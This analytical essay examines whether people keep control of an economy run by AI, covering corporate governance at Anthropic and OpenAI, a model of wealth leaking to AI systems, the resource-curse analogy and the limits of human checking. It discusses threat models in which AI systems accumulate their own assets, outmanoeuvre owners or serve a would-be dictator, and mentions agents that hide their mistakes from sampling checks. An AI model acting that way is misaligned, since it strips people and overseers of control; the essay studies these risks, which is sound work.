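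The way AI systems get their aims gives some reason for optimism. They learn from human writing and from training that people design, so in that respect they are more like descendants than invaders, whose aims formed elsewhere. But human heirs have fought over inheritances despite their shared origins, and competition could favour AI systems that spend less on people, much as it could favour firms that skip human approval. An AI in sole charge would escape that competition, but no rival could restrain it if it turned against people.

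### What people think control is for

Suppose everyone agreed that an AI system given control of the economy would make every person ten times richer, never harm anyone and never give control back. Some people would accept, because they value control mainly as a way to get a good life. Others would refuse, because they think people should govern themselves even when they do it badly. Altman appeals to this second idea when he calls losing all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei seems to share it to some extent, since he has said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

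Evidence that people could reliably keep control would refute the claim that handover is unavoidable, but it would not refute Alexander, who would give up control by choice, or a successionist who thinks the future belongs to AI. Evidence that people will lose control would not show that they should welcome losing it. Settling these disagreements also requires deciding how much self-government is worth to people, whether AI systems' interests count, and who has the right to make a permanent choice for everyone else.

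## Does owning capital mean controlling it?

Owning capital would keep people in control only if those who own a machine, or a share in the company that runs it, can direct what it does. Shareholders in large companies often can't, even though the managers are human and the law gives shareholders the final vote.

### How shareholders lost control to managers

A family that owns a whole mill can dismiss its manager the same day. Suppose instead that 100,000 people own the mill in equal parts, and the manager wastes $10 million a year. A shareholder who investigates, hires lawyers and persuades thousands of strangers to vote the manager out will gain $100 a year. Most shareholders sensibly do nothing, or sell. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described this separation of ownership from control in 1932, when many of the largest American companies already had so many small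 shareholders that none of them could direct the managers.

The shares had spread among many owners because the stock market had grown, rich investors wanted to diversify, and the government was acting against monopolies. Some leading families also sold their controlling blocks, wrongly believing they would stay in control without them. In almost every other country, large shareholders kept their blocks, so economic growth does not by itself separate ownership from control.

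Index funds bring the scattered votes back together, but fund managers cast them instead of savers. The managers have enough votes to influence companies but limited reason to use them. Their funds compete mainly on low fees and can't sell their shares in a badly run company while it is still in the index.

Founders' shares separate votes from money more openly. Under a dual-class structure, a company sells ordinary shares to the public while its founders keep a class with far more votes. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap both have such shares, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than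 one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control raises returns, since founders of the most promising companies may be better able to demand it.

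### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading AI companies separate ownership from control more than most companies do. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares. In October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside profit and is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

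| Company | Holder | Claim on the company's value | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, through one special share | None from that share | 50.1% of general votes |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, through another special share | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| Anthropic | Holders of ordinary shares | In proportion to their shares | 49.9% of general votes between them |
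| Anthropic | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, through a separate class | In proportion to their shares | No votes from that class, unless the law requires them |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints every director and can replace them |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% | Appoints no directors |

Anthropic's founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company by Lichtenberg's figures. If they give away 80% of that stake, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes, even if it issues more shares. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their special share follows the public's votes. The special share lapses if the group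 that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Microsoft held slightly more of OpenAI than the Foundation did when the restructuring closed, but only the Foundation can appoint directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The campaign Not For Private Gain says the Foundation does not have the exclusive right to dismiss them.

These arrangements undermine the idea that owning capital brings control, but they also offer people a way to keep control with very little capital. If an elected body held a voting share like the Anthropic founders', it could keep a majority of the votes in an AI-run company however small people's financial stake became. This would work only if the law protected the share and the company obeyed the vote.

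Legal power over a company may not be enough to control it, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but could not direct the company either (Confino, 2023). Altman was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

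The directors could dismiss Altman but could not run OpenAI without its employees. If AI systems that obeyed the board had been doing the employees' work, the dismissal might have lasted. If the board had instead depended on an AI system it could neither understand nor replace, it would have been in the same position as it was with the employees in 2023.

Since the restructuring, a Foundation safety committee has had explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Altman, or someone designated in his place, still makes the ordinary release decisions. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. These nine must therefore decide whether to give up revenue for the mission while also being accountable for that revenue.

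Anthropic's trust chooses most of the company's directors but has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

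### Millidge's five reasons

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owners would lose their relative power in an AI economy even if people started with all the capital, the law held and nobody used force. Millidge gives five reasons, assuming AI systems that act for themselves and can build up their own assets.

The most valuable kind of capital can change. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories, canals and railways then earned far more, and people who had started with much less became richer than the landowners. In an AI economy, the most valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has yet invented. To keep their wealth, owners of today's offices and oil fields would have to exchange them for the new assets before the old ones lost their value.

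Buying a share of everything would solve this problem, but Millidge doubts that anyone can do it. An index fund holds companies that are already large, so a successful firm's early growth goes to whoever owned it before it entered the index. Much of the growth in a technological upheaval comes from new firms, and some need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. Even a professional investor can't buy into every start-up in Silicon Valley.

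Owners can also lose value to the people or machines that use their property. A landlord who rents out wheat fields knows roughly what each field yields and can charge nearly all the surplus as rent. Suppose an industrialist wants a field for a factory that will earn £1,000 a year. The landlord knows only that the field earns £100 under wheat, and the neighbours have similar fields to let, so the rent comes to perhaps £120. The industrialist keeps £880 and can buy land with it. An AI system that rented computing power from people could profit in the same way, if it could keep what it earned above the rent. To prevent this, owners would have to act as a monopoly and know what every customer could afford to pay.

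Millidge's next reason is that growth magnifies small losses to AI systems. Whatever the systems gain in one round of growth earns returns in the next, and rapid growth shortens the time between rounds.

The last reason, which Berle and Means found in human companies, is that managers know the business, work on it every day and care about it more than investors who each own small stakes in many firms. AI managers would know still more, act faster and perhaps coordinate better with each other. Owners might therefore lose practical control long before they lost their majority of the shares.

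This last reason is the best supported, because it already holds for human managers and doesn't require AI systems to own anything. The other four explain how particular owners fall behind, but humanity as a whole falls behind only if the winners are AI systems. If people own every new firm and every AI system, whatever a landowner loses goes to another person. Trammell and Patel assume this, so they expect wealth to concentrate among the richest people instead of passing to AI systems.

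### How fast people's share would shrink

Millidge writes that keeping ownership of a fast-growing economy is essentially mathematically impossible unless existing owners capture 100% of the value. A simple model can test this claim. In the model, a fraction λ of the gains on people's capital leaks to AI systems. The two groups are otherwise the same, in that their capital earns the same return and both reinvest all of it.

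While the economy doubles, $100 of people's capital earns another $100, but a fraction λ of those earnings leaks away. People end up with $100 × (2 − λ), when they would need $200 to keep pace. Each doubling therefore multiplies their share of all capital by (2 − λ)/2.

| Fraction of gains that leaks | Doublings until people's share halves | Time at 3% growth a year | Time at 30% growth a year | Share left after ten doublings, starting from 100% |
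|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 3,200 years | 365 years | 95% |
| 10% | 13.5 | 317 years | 36 years | 60% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 57 years | 6 years | 6% |

A leak of 1%, meaning that 1% of new wealth goes to something other than people, is nearly harmless. People's share would halve only after about 138 doublings, when the economy would be more than 10⁴¹ times its starting size, which is far more growth than anyone needs to plan for. With a 50% leak and 30% annual growth, people would lose most of their share within a generation, although their wealth would still grow by half each time the economy doubled.

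Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, which points to the bottom row. But the rest now goes to other people, such as founders, employees and customers, so his estimate is little help in judging λ, which counts only what ends up under AI systems' own control. For λ to be large, AI systems would need a way to hold assets for themselves, legally or in practice.

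The model so far has value flowing in only one direction. Suppose people also receive a fraction τ of AI-held capital every year, for example through a tax. If capital grows at a rate g and people own a share h of it, they lose λgh a year relative to the whole economy and gain τ(1 − h). The two are equal when

h = τ/(τ + λg)

With a transfer of 2%, a leak of 10% and growth of 30%, people's share settles at 40%. If people own 40 units of capital and AI systems own 60, people's capital gains 12 units in a year, of which 1.2 leak to AI systems. The transfer brings back 2% of 60, which is also 1.2, so people now have 52 units out of 130, still 40%. If they had started with a 10% share, it would have risen towards 40%.

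At 3% growth, the same leak and transfer would leave people with 87%. At 30% growth, people keep a majority only if the transfer is above 3% a year. If AI systems also earned 35% on their investments while people earned 30%, the 2% transfer would keep people's share at only about 23%.

Millidge is therefore right that any steady leak eventually takes people's share towards zero if nothing flows back. Millidge is wrong, though, that people must capture everything to keep a substantial share, because a small leak or a large enough transfer would let them keep one. Neither is guaranteed, and in the 40% example people would collect the transfer from AI systems that already own most of the economy.

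### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of Europe's landowning aristocracy. It held most of the capital and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began, but within one or two centuries it had become a minor force, in many countries without much violence.

British probate records, which show what people left when they died, support part of this story. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) collected every available probate grant for hereditary peers over 160 years. It found no fall in their wealth in the period beginning in the 1870s, either in absolute terms or relative to other people. Historians had generally dated the peers' economic decline to that decade, when cheap imported food pushed down farm prices and rents. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. According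 to The Conversation, peers left an average of over £20 million each in the early twentieth century, in today's money, and later about £5 million. From the 1980s their wealth recovered to Victorian levels in real terms, but not relative to everyone else's.

The figures understate the older families' decline between the wars because governments made rich businessmen into peers. The records also leave out land that families held in legal settlements and wealth they hid from the tax authorities. Bond and Morton cite an estimate that hidden wealth accounts for 20–32% of the apparent fall in wealth among the richest Britons up to 1992.

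Britain's peers lost political power before they lost their fortunes. They were still the country's ruling class around 1900, well over a century after the first factories. Then new parties grew, and in 1911 Parliament ended the House of Lords' power to block budgets. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1920 and reached 80% after the Second World War. Industrial fortunes shrank too, and the share of wealth held by the richest 1% of Britons fell from around 70% at the start of the century to below 20% in the 1980s.

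That order of events fits Millidge's conclusion better than it fits the five reasons. New kinds of capital made farmland less important, but peers stayed rich through the worst decades for farming. Their largest losses came under governments they no longer controlled. Bond and Morton also attribute the decline more to the political and fiscal climate after the war than to anything peculiar to aristocrats. For people living on AI companies' profits, the corresponding danger would be losing control of the state first and then losing their capital.

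Old fortunes also shrink relative to the average, even without a revolution. Between 1858 and 2012, English families with rare surnames passed on about 70–75% of their wealth advantage from one generation to the next, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, descendants of a family with ten times the average wealth could expect to have about one and a half times the average after five generations.

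### Why some aristocrats adapted

Some aristocrats married into new money. *The Downton Abbey Effect* (Naked Capitalism, 2021) describes how some chose brides from British business families over brides from landed ones throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and how more married American heiresses when wheat prices fell in the late nineteenth century. The very richest often owned assets that were easier to sell at a good price than farmland, and from the 1880s they put the proceeds into shares in a wide range of companies. By the 1920s, land yielded about 3% a year and securities 7–8%, so families that had kept their farms because they had always owned them lost a lot of potential income.

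People could copy the investors by moving their savings into computing power early. They would have a harder time copying the bridegrooms.

Few aristocrats tried to stop industrialisation, although it weakened them as a class. Each could gain from a mine, a railway or a growing town on the family's land. As one of Millidge's readers put it, they were individuals with no common interest in keeping everyone else out of power. The same could be true of people who each profit from letting AI systems manage a little more.

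Another reader thought the aristocracy was a poor example because the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families whose fortunes survived. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3–4 million nobles in a population of 170–190 million, and revolutions and land reforms wiped out many of their fortunes. Britain's few hundred peers were a tiny, lucky group. This dispute is mostly about whether the heirs live well, which doesn't settle whether they have control, since few British peers now decide what the country builds. Millidge had already accepted that a minor rich person today may live better than a lord did centuries ago.

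A more damaging reply is that industrialists worked for themselves, whereas AI systems could work for their owners. If companies can make AI systems that are both competitive and completely loyal, people will have managers and investors as capable as any rival's. It would be as if aristocrats with 90% of the capital had also had 90% of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. In the leakage model, λ would then be close to zero. Nobody has yet solved the problem of making such systems, but a solution would answer Millidge's point about managers as well as the point about leakage.

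Millidge proposes preventing the creation of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people. Millidge thinks companies would have little economic reason to build such systems because obedient tools are more useful. One reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue a goal for years is worth more than one who needs new instructions every day. Both could be right, since a company may want an AI system that can plan for ten years but not one that keeps the profits. Even so, a system that plans that far ahead would be harder to supervise.

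### How to tell whether owners still direct AI-run firms

The best evidence of whether owners control a company would come from cases in which they want something its AI system advises against. High profits and unanimous board votes would be weak evidence, because a board that approves everything the system proposes may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading the proposals.

The shareholders of an AI-run shipping company might vote to abandon a profitable route because they object to the cargo. They are in charge if the ships leave the route within weeks and no subsidiary quietly takes it over, but probably not if the vote leads only to a year of studies explaining why withdrawal is impractical. Owners could run a similar test by asking for a large dividend when the AI system plans to reinvest the money.

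Owners also need to be able to replace the AI system that runs their firm, because a right to dismiss the management is of little use if using it would close the firm. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive and most employees threatened to leave. Owners could practise by handing one division to a rival system, or to people, and measuring how long the division takes to recover.

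Economists could look for the same thing across many firms by studying AI-run companies that change owners. If a charity buys a drug company from a hedge fund, the company's research should move towards the diseases the charity cares about. If AI-run firms behaved the same way whoever owned them, while human-run firms in the same industries still changed with their owners, owners would be losing control of the AI-run firms. The comparison with human-run firms is necessary because competition can make any company ignore its owner's preferences.

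Auditors could estimate the leak directly by tracing an AI-run firm's gains to the accounts they end up in and checking who can spend them. Money that no person can redirect would count as leakage, even if the account were in a person's name.

The best evidence that oversight powers work at the AI companies would be a public case in which OpenAI's safety committee halted a release that Altman wanted, or Anthropic's trust replaced a director against the founders' wishes, and the decision held. These powers can also work without being used, if executives change their plans because they expect a veto. Outsiders would find that hard to detect because the companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker.

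## Would governments still protect people's property and voice?

Britain's peers lost control of Parliament before they lost most of their wealth. Shareholders in AI companies would also depend on the state, because their shares have value only while a government enforces their claims.

### Property needs a government behind it

Suppose an AI-run company stops paying dividends to a retired teacher who owns some of its shares. The teacher can sue, and if the company ignores the judgment, the court can order a bank to hand over the money or send officers to seize equipment. Without a government able and willing to do this, the teacher would have no way to make the company pay.

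Governments can also take property away. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies collected most of the profits from oil outside the West. The companies had contracts, but governments controlled the land where they drilled, and in the 1970s almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) cites an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

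Adam Smith traced government to property. Once some herders owned far more than others, they needed an authority to protect what they had. Carvalho expects the new wealth from AI to create institutions that protect it in the same way. That would not reassure the teacher much, since a government can protect a few large fortunes without protecting small ones.

### What governments get from people now

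Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of the UK's. A government that relies on these taxes collects more when people are healthy and skilled. Suppose a child's schooling costs $150,000 and raises their lifetime earnings by $600,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $180,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $60,000, the government gets back only $18,000, much less than it spent, even though school might be just as good for the child.

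Governments also need people to serve as soldiers, police officers, judges and tax collectors, and these people can refuse orders. Other citizens can strike, revolt or vote. Carvalho notes that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories' output.

Full automation would end the threat of strikes and most tax revenue from work. It would leave the right to vote in place, but an election changes who governs only if officials, courts and soldiers act on the result.

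### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their power. If AI did the work, companies would earn their income from AI, governments would tax those companies, and neither would get much back from spending on schools, training or wages. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that many economists see in countries rich in oil or minerals. A state that lives mainly on such resources, instead of taxing its people's work, is called a rentier state.

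Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, as a common reply holds, their wishes won't keep a school open if nobody with money has a reason to fund it. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone a basic income, but it might then fall behind rival countries that let the companies reinvest everything. Drago and Laine also expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run them.

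One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the corporate tax share rose towards those oil shares, it would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that a government had stopped caring about its people, since Norwegians have done very well out of oil.

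Governments might also struggle to collect the new taxes. In Carvalho's example, a family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If the factory instead makes robots that cook, clean and grow food on the family's land, the family no longer buys or sells anything the government can tax.

### What oil has done to democracy

Political scientists have been testing the comparison's main premise for over two decades. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) followed countries over time instead of comparing oil states with other states, and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with less democracy. In a later version with data going back to 1800, they examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. More resource income went with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy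 in 19.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, so most of those two centuries provide little evidence about governments that live on oil. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the producers, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500 of oil per person. Oil states became more democratic over the period, but much less than countries without oil did.

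Oil's estimated effect on democracy is modest. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, or by 4.7 points if the effect begins in 1984 instead of 1980. They think this understates how much oil helps dictators, because the model also includes democracies, and other studies find that oil has no average effect on those.

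If oil money keeps dictators in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores were about 9 points out of 100 above the trend, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the first decade, while protests grew and elections became more competitive. This fits the theory well, although other events could have coincided with the peaks. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil.

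Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that the curse is general. They find it mainly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and think the small Gulf states distort the statistics because the data include only those that survived. Latin American oil producers and Indonesia became democratic, and oil may have helped some new democracies last. Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei, in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, link oil price shocks to an increase of around 0.4 percentage points in the chance of becoming a democracy.

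In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that more oil was associated with less democracy, though the strength of the link varied considerably between regions and kinds of institution. The evidence therefore suggests that oil tends to help existing dictators, with many exceptions, but gives little reason to think it destroys established democracies.

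### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption and a press that watched the government closely. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* attributes much of the difference between Norway and other oil states to this history, because democratic leaders are less likely than dictators to grab resources to stay in power.

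Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions. Teodoro Obiang has ruled it since the 1970s, when it was desperately poor. Obiang's small circle controls the oil money, and most people still live in abject poverty. Infant mortality fell only from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked for the same pattern in 12 countries by comparing each with a weighted average of similar countries without large oil discoveries. In the years after discoveries peaked, democracy was on average 8% lower than in the comparison group. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, had no significant decline. Twelve countries are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits Norway's experience.

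Oman was also an autocracy, with about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Yet child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that Oman's rulers spent money on the public because they feared subversion in the 1960s and 1970s. *Position* (2026), a paper that applies the oil comparison to AI, names Oman among the rentier states and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's health record.

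Omanis became much healthier without gaining the power to choose their government. People in an AI economy might likewise receive generous benefits and still have no say in how the government used its land, energy and machines. They might also lose the benefits, because a ruler who paid them for fear of revolt could stop once that fear had gone. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolt much less threatening.

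### Where AI differs from oil

The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, was a democracy long before it had AI. In that respect it resembles Norway more than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway still gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army and ministries. No oil state has been able to do without its people altogether, so the research can't show what would happen to a democracy that could.

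Oil also began to hold back democracy only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. Most income from AI now goes to companies first. If they kept it, governments could end up short of money instead of independent of their citizens. Carvalho expects governments to bargain with AI companies for revenue and to give the companies a say in how to spend it. Voters would still lose influence, but to the companies rather than to a ruler living on AI income.

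### Ruling without many people's cooperation

A dictator today needs supporters to administer the country and prevent uprisings. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a dictator would no longer need them if loyal AI systems could perform the state's key functions.

Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to stay in the capital, the tax office to freeze opponents' accounts and the land registry to transfer their property. Today, thousands of people would have to carry out these orders, and many could refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If obedient AI systems did those jobs, they would carry out the orders. The president could then leave every property law in place but enforce only supporters' claims.

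Drago and Laine compare this with the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to equip much larger armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI would resemble bronze if only a few governments or companies could afford the computing power to use it in war, and iron if almost anyone could.

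Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China already respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduce it. China also exports the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. This is evidence that AI can make repression cheaper, but not yet that rulers can manage without people, because human police officers still have to act on what the systems detect.

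*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely on fear of punishment and on loyalty, neither of which would restrain an AI agent that broke the law. They would also face more unemployed and discontented citizens. But the first problem arises only if the AI systems disobey, and obedient ones could help control the citizens.

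Obedient AI could also limit rulers. For example, programmers could make an automated army refuse to act inside the country without a court's approval, though this would work only if nobody could secretly change the software. Drago and Laine think AI would leave fewer people in control of armies but could make armies follow rules more strictly, and they are unsure whether coups would become easier overall.

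### What voters and workers can still do

Rich countries already spend heavily on people who will never repay the cost through work, including pensioners, so Drago and Laine's account of why governments care about people is too narrow. Carvalho, who is otherwise pessimistic, says the US could not dismantle its welfare state, because ending Social Security, the public pension system, would be politically disastrous. But today's pensioners have the support of workers who expect their own pensions, and of voters whom governments still have to obey.

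In a much larger economy, supporting everyone would also take only a small share of output. Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition between countries persist at every level of wealth, so a government might resent even a small cost. It might, but it would be less tempted to cut people off than the government of a poor oil state.

Constitutions and political habits could also outlast the economic conditions that produced them, as they did in Norway. Drago and Laine accept that institutions strongly resist change, but expect incentives to outweigh that resistance in the long run. They also point out that 2024 was the nineteenth consecutive year of declining freedom worldwide.

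AI might also make citizens more powerful. A tenants' group could use it to go through a city's budget, draft a law and find thousands of supporters. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that individual users control, partly for this reason. How much AI would help citizens depends on whether their systems could keep up with the government's. Carvalho thinks the release in January 2025 of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model that anyone could download, made it more likely that advanced AI would be widely available.

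The best time to use all these powers is while governments still depend on people, so *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. People may not feel the urgency. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by Carvalho, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers in general, but only 28% expected a major effect on their own job.

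So far, organised workers have won clearer victories over automation than voters have. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. American dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 failed to get a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups succeeded because employers still needed them, so their victories show only what people can do before full automation.

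Votes still count legally when jobs disappear, so they matter more for the long run. Some politicians want to slow automation. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks to protect working people. The economist Tyler Cowen expects much stronger opposition once AI visibly changes people's lives, but does not predict who will win. Speeches and proposals do not yet show that voters can steer the AI economy. A law that passed despite the leading companies' opposition, cost them a lot of money and was still in force years later would be much better evidence.

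## Can people check what AI agents decide?

Voters, shareholders and boards can correct an AI agent's bad decision only if someone notices that it was bad. Noticing takes time and expertise, and people may run short of both as agents make more decisions.

### Why checking could fall behind

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing power gets cheaper and AI systems learn more. The cost of verification, or checking that the work is what its principal wanted, falls much more slowly because it depends on experienced people's time and sometimes on waiting years to see how a decision turns out. They call the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap".

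This would explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first. Anyone can judge a picture in seconds, but an engineer might need weeks to check an agent's plan for a factory, and the worst faults might not appear for ten years.

In this account, the dangerous work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm can still profit from automating this work without checking it, especially if someone else pays for the mistakes. If enough firms do this, they create what Catalini and colleagues call a hollow economy, in which recorded output soars while less and less of it is what people wanted.

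People could also get worse at checking. Junior lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting hundreds of ordinary ones. A law firm that has AI draft all its ordinary contracts will eventually run out of senior lawyers who can judge the AI's work. Meanwhile, its current experts may be writing down what they know to train the systems that will replace them.

### A company with 1,000 hours for checking

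A company's experts can spend 1,000 hours a month checking its AI agents' work. At first the agents do 2,000 jobs a month and each job takes half an hour to check, so the experts check them all. The number of jobs then doubles every year, while better tools cut the time per check by 10% a year.

A sound job is worth $100. One job in ten is faulty. A faulty job is worth nothing and does $1,000 of damage unless an expert catches and fixes it. The company records every job in its accounts at $100.

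| Year | Jobs a month | Jobs the experts can check | Share checked | Recorded value | Value after damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,222 | 56% | $400,000 | $204,000 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 2,743 | 17% | $1.6 million | $142,000 |
| 5 | 64,000 | 3,387 | 5% | $6.4 million | −$267,000 |

An unchecked job loses $10 on average, so a company that paid for all the damage would not run unchecked jobs. But if customers or strangers bear half the damage, the company gains $40 on average from each unchecked job and has a reason to keep running them.

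The error rate matters as much as the hours. If fewer than one job in eleven were faulty, unchecked work would add value on average, and at one in a hundred it would add an average of $89 per job. Agents could do more work than people could check without hollowing out the economy, provided they became reliable fast enough.

The experts can also estimate how often the agents make mistakes without checking every job. In year 5, they could estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point by checking a random sample of 3,387 jobs. The company could then stop using unchecked work, or use it only where mistakes would do little harm.

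Sampling is a poor way to catch rare disasters. If one job in 100,000 does $10 million of damage, the damage averages $100 per job, which is as much as a job is worth. Yet the experts would have only about a 3% chance of finding one of these disasters in a month's sample. An agent that deliberately hid its mistakes would be even harder to catch.

Catalini and colleagues derive the widening gap from a model rather than from measurements. Checking also doesn't always depend on how much time people have. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof of any length, leaving people to confirm only that it proves the theorem they asked about, but no similar program can confirm that a merger was wise.

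### How much AI companies have handed over

The companies that build AI use it heavily, and several publish figures on their use. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, and Infobae reported a later figure from the company's October securities filing. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives Anthropic's estimate of how much research its AI system, Claude, leads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, and the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports Google DeepMind's.

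| Company | What it measured | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of the company's code that Claude wrote | 80% by June, over 90% in September |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention, for tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
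| OpenAI | The same, for tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Google DeepMind | Share of code changes that AI made | 91.3% as of September |
| Google DeepMind | Share of requests to merge code that took fewer than three rounds of human instruction | 11.9% as of September |

Google DeepMind reports that AI wrote nine tenths of the code changes, but that people still set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts in 88.1% of cases. The amount of AI-written code is therefore a poor measure of human control, because a line counts as AI-written whether a person specified exactly what it should do or left everything to the agent.

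Anthropic's 26% figure comes closer to measuring who was in charge, but the company's own models made the ratings behind it, so even this measure of delegation depends partly on AI judgement. People also supervised the work that Claude led.

OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise may not be due to better agents alone. Success also varied by task, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8-hour range had still needed at least one human intervention.

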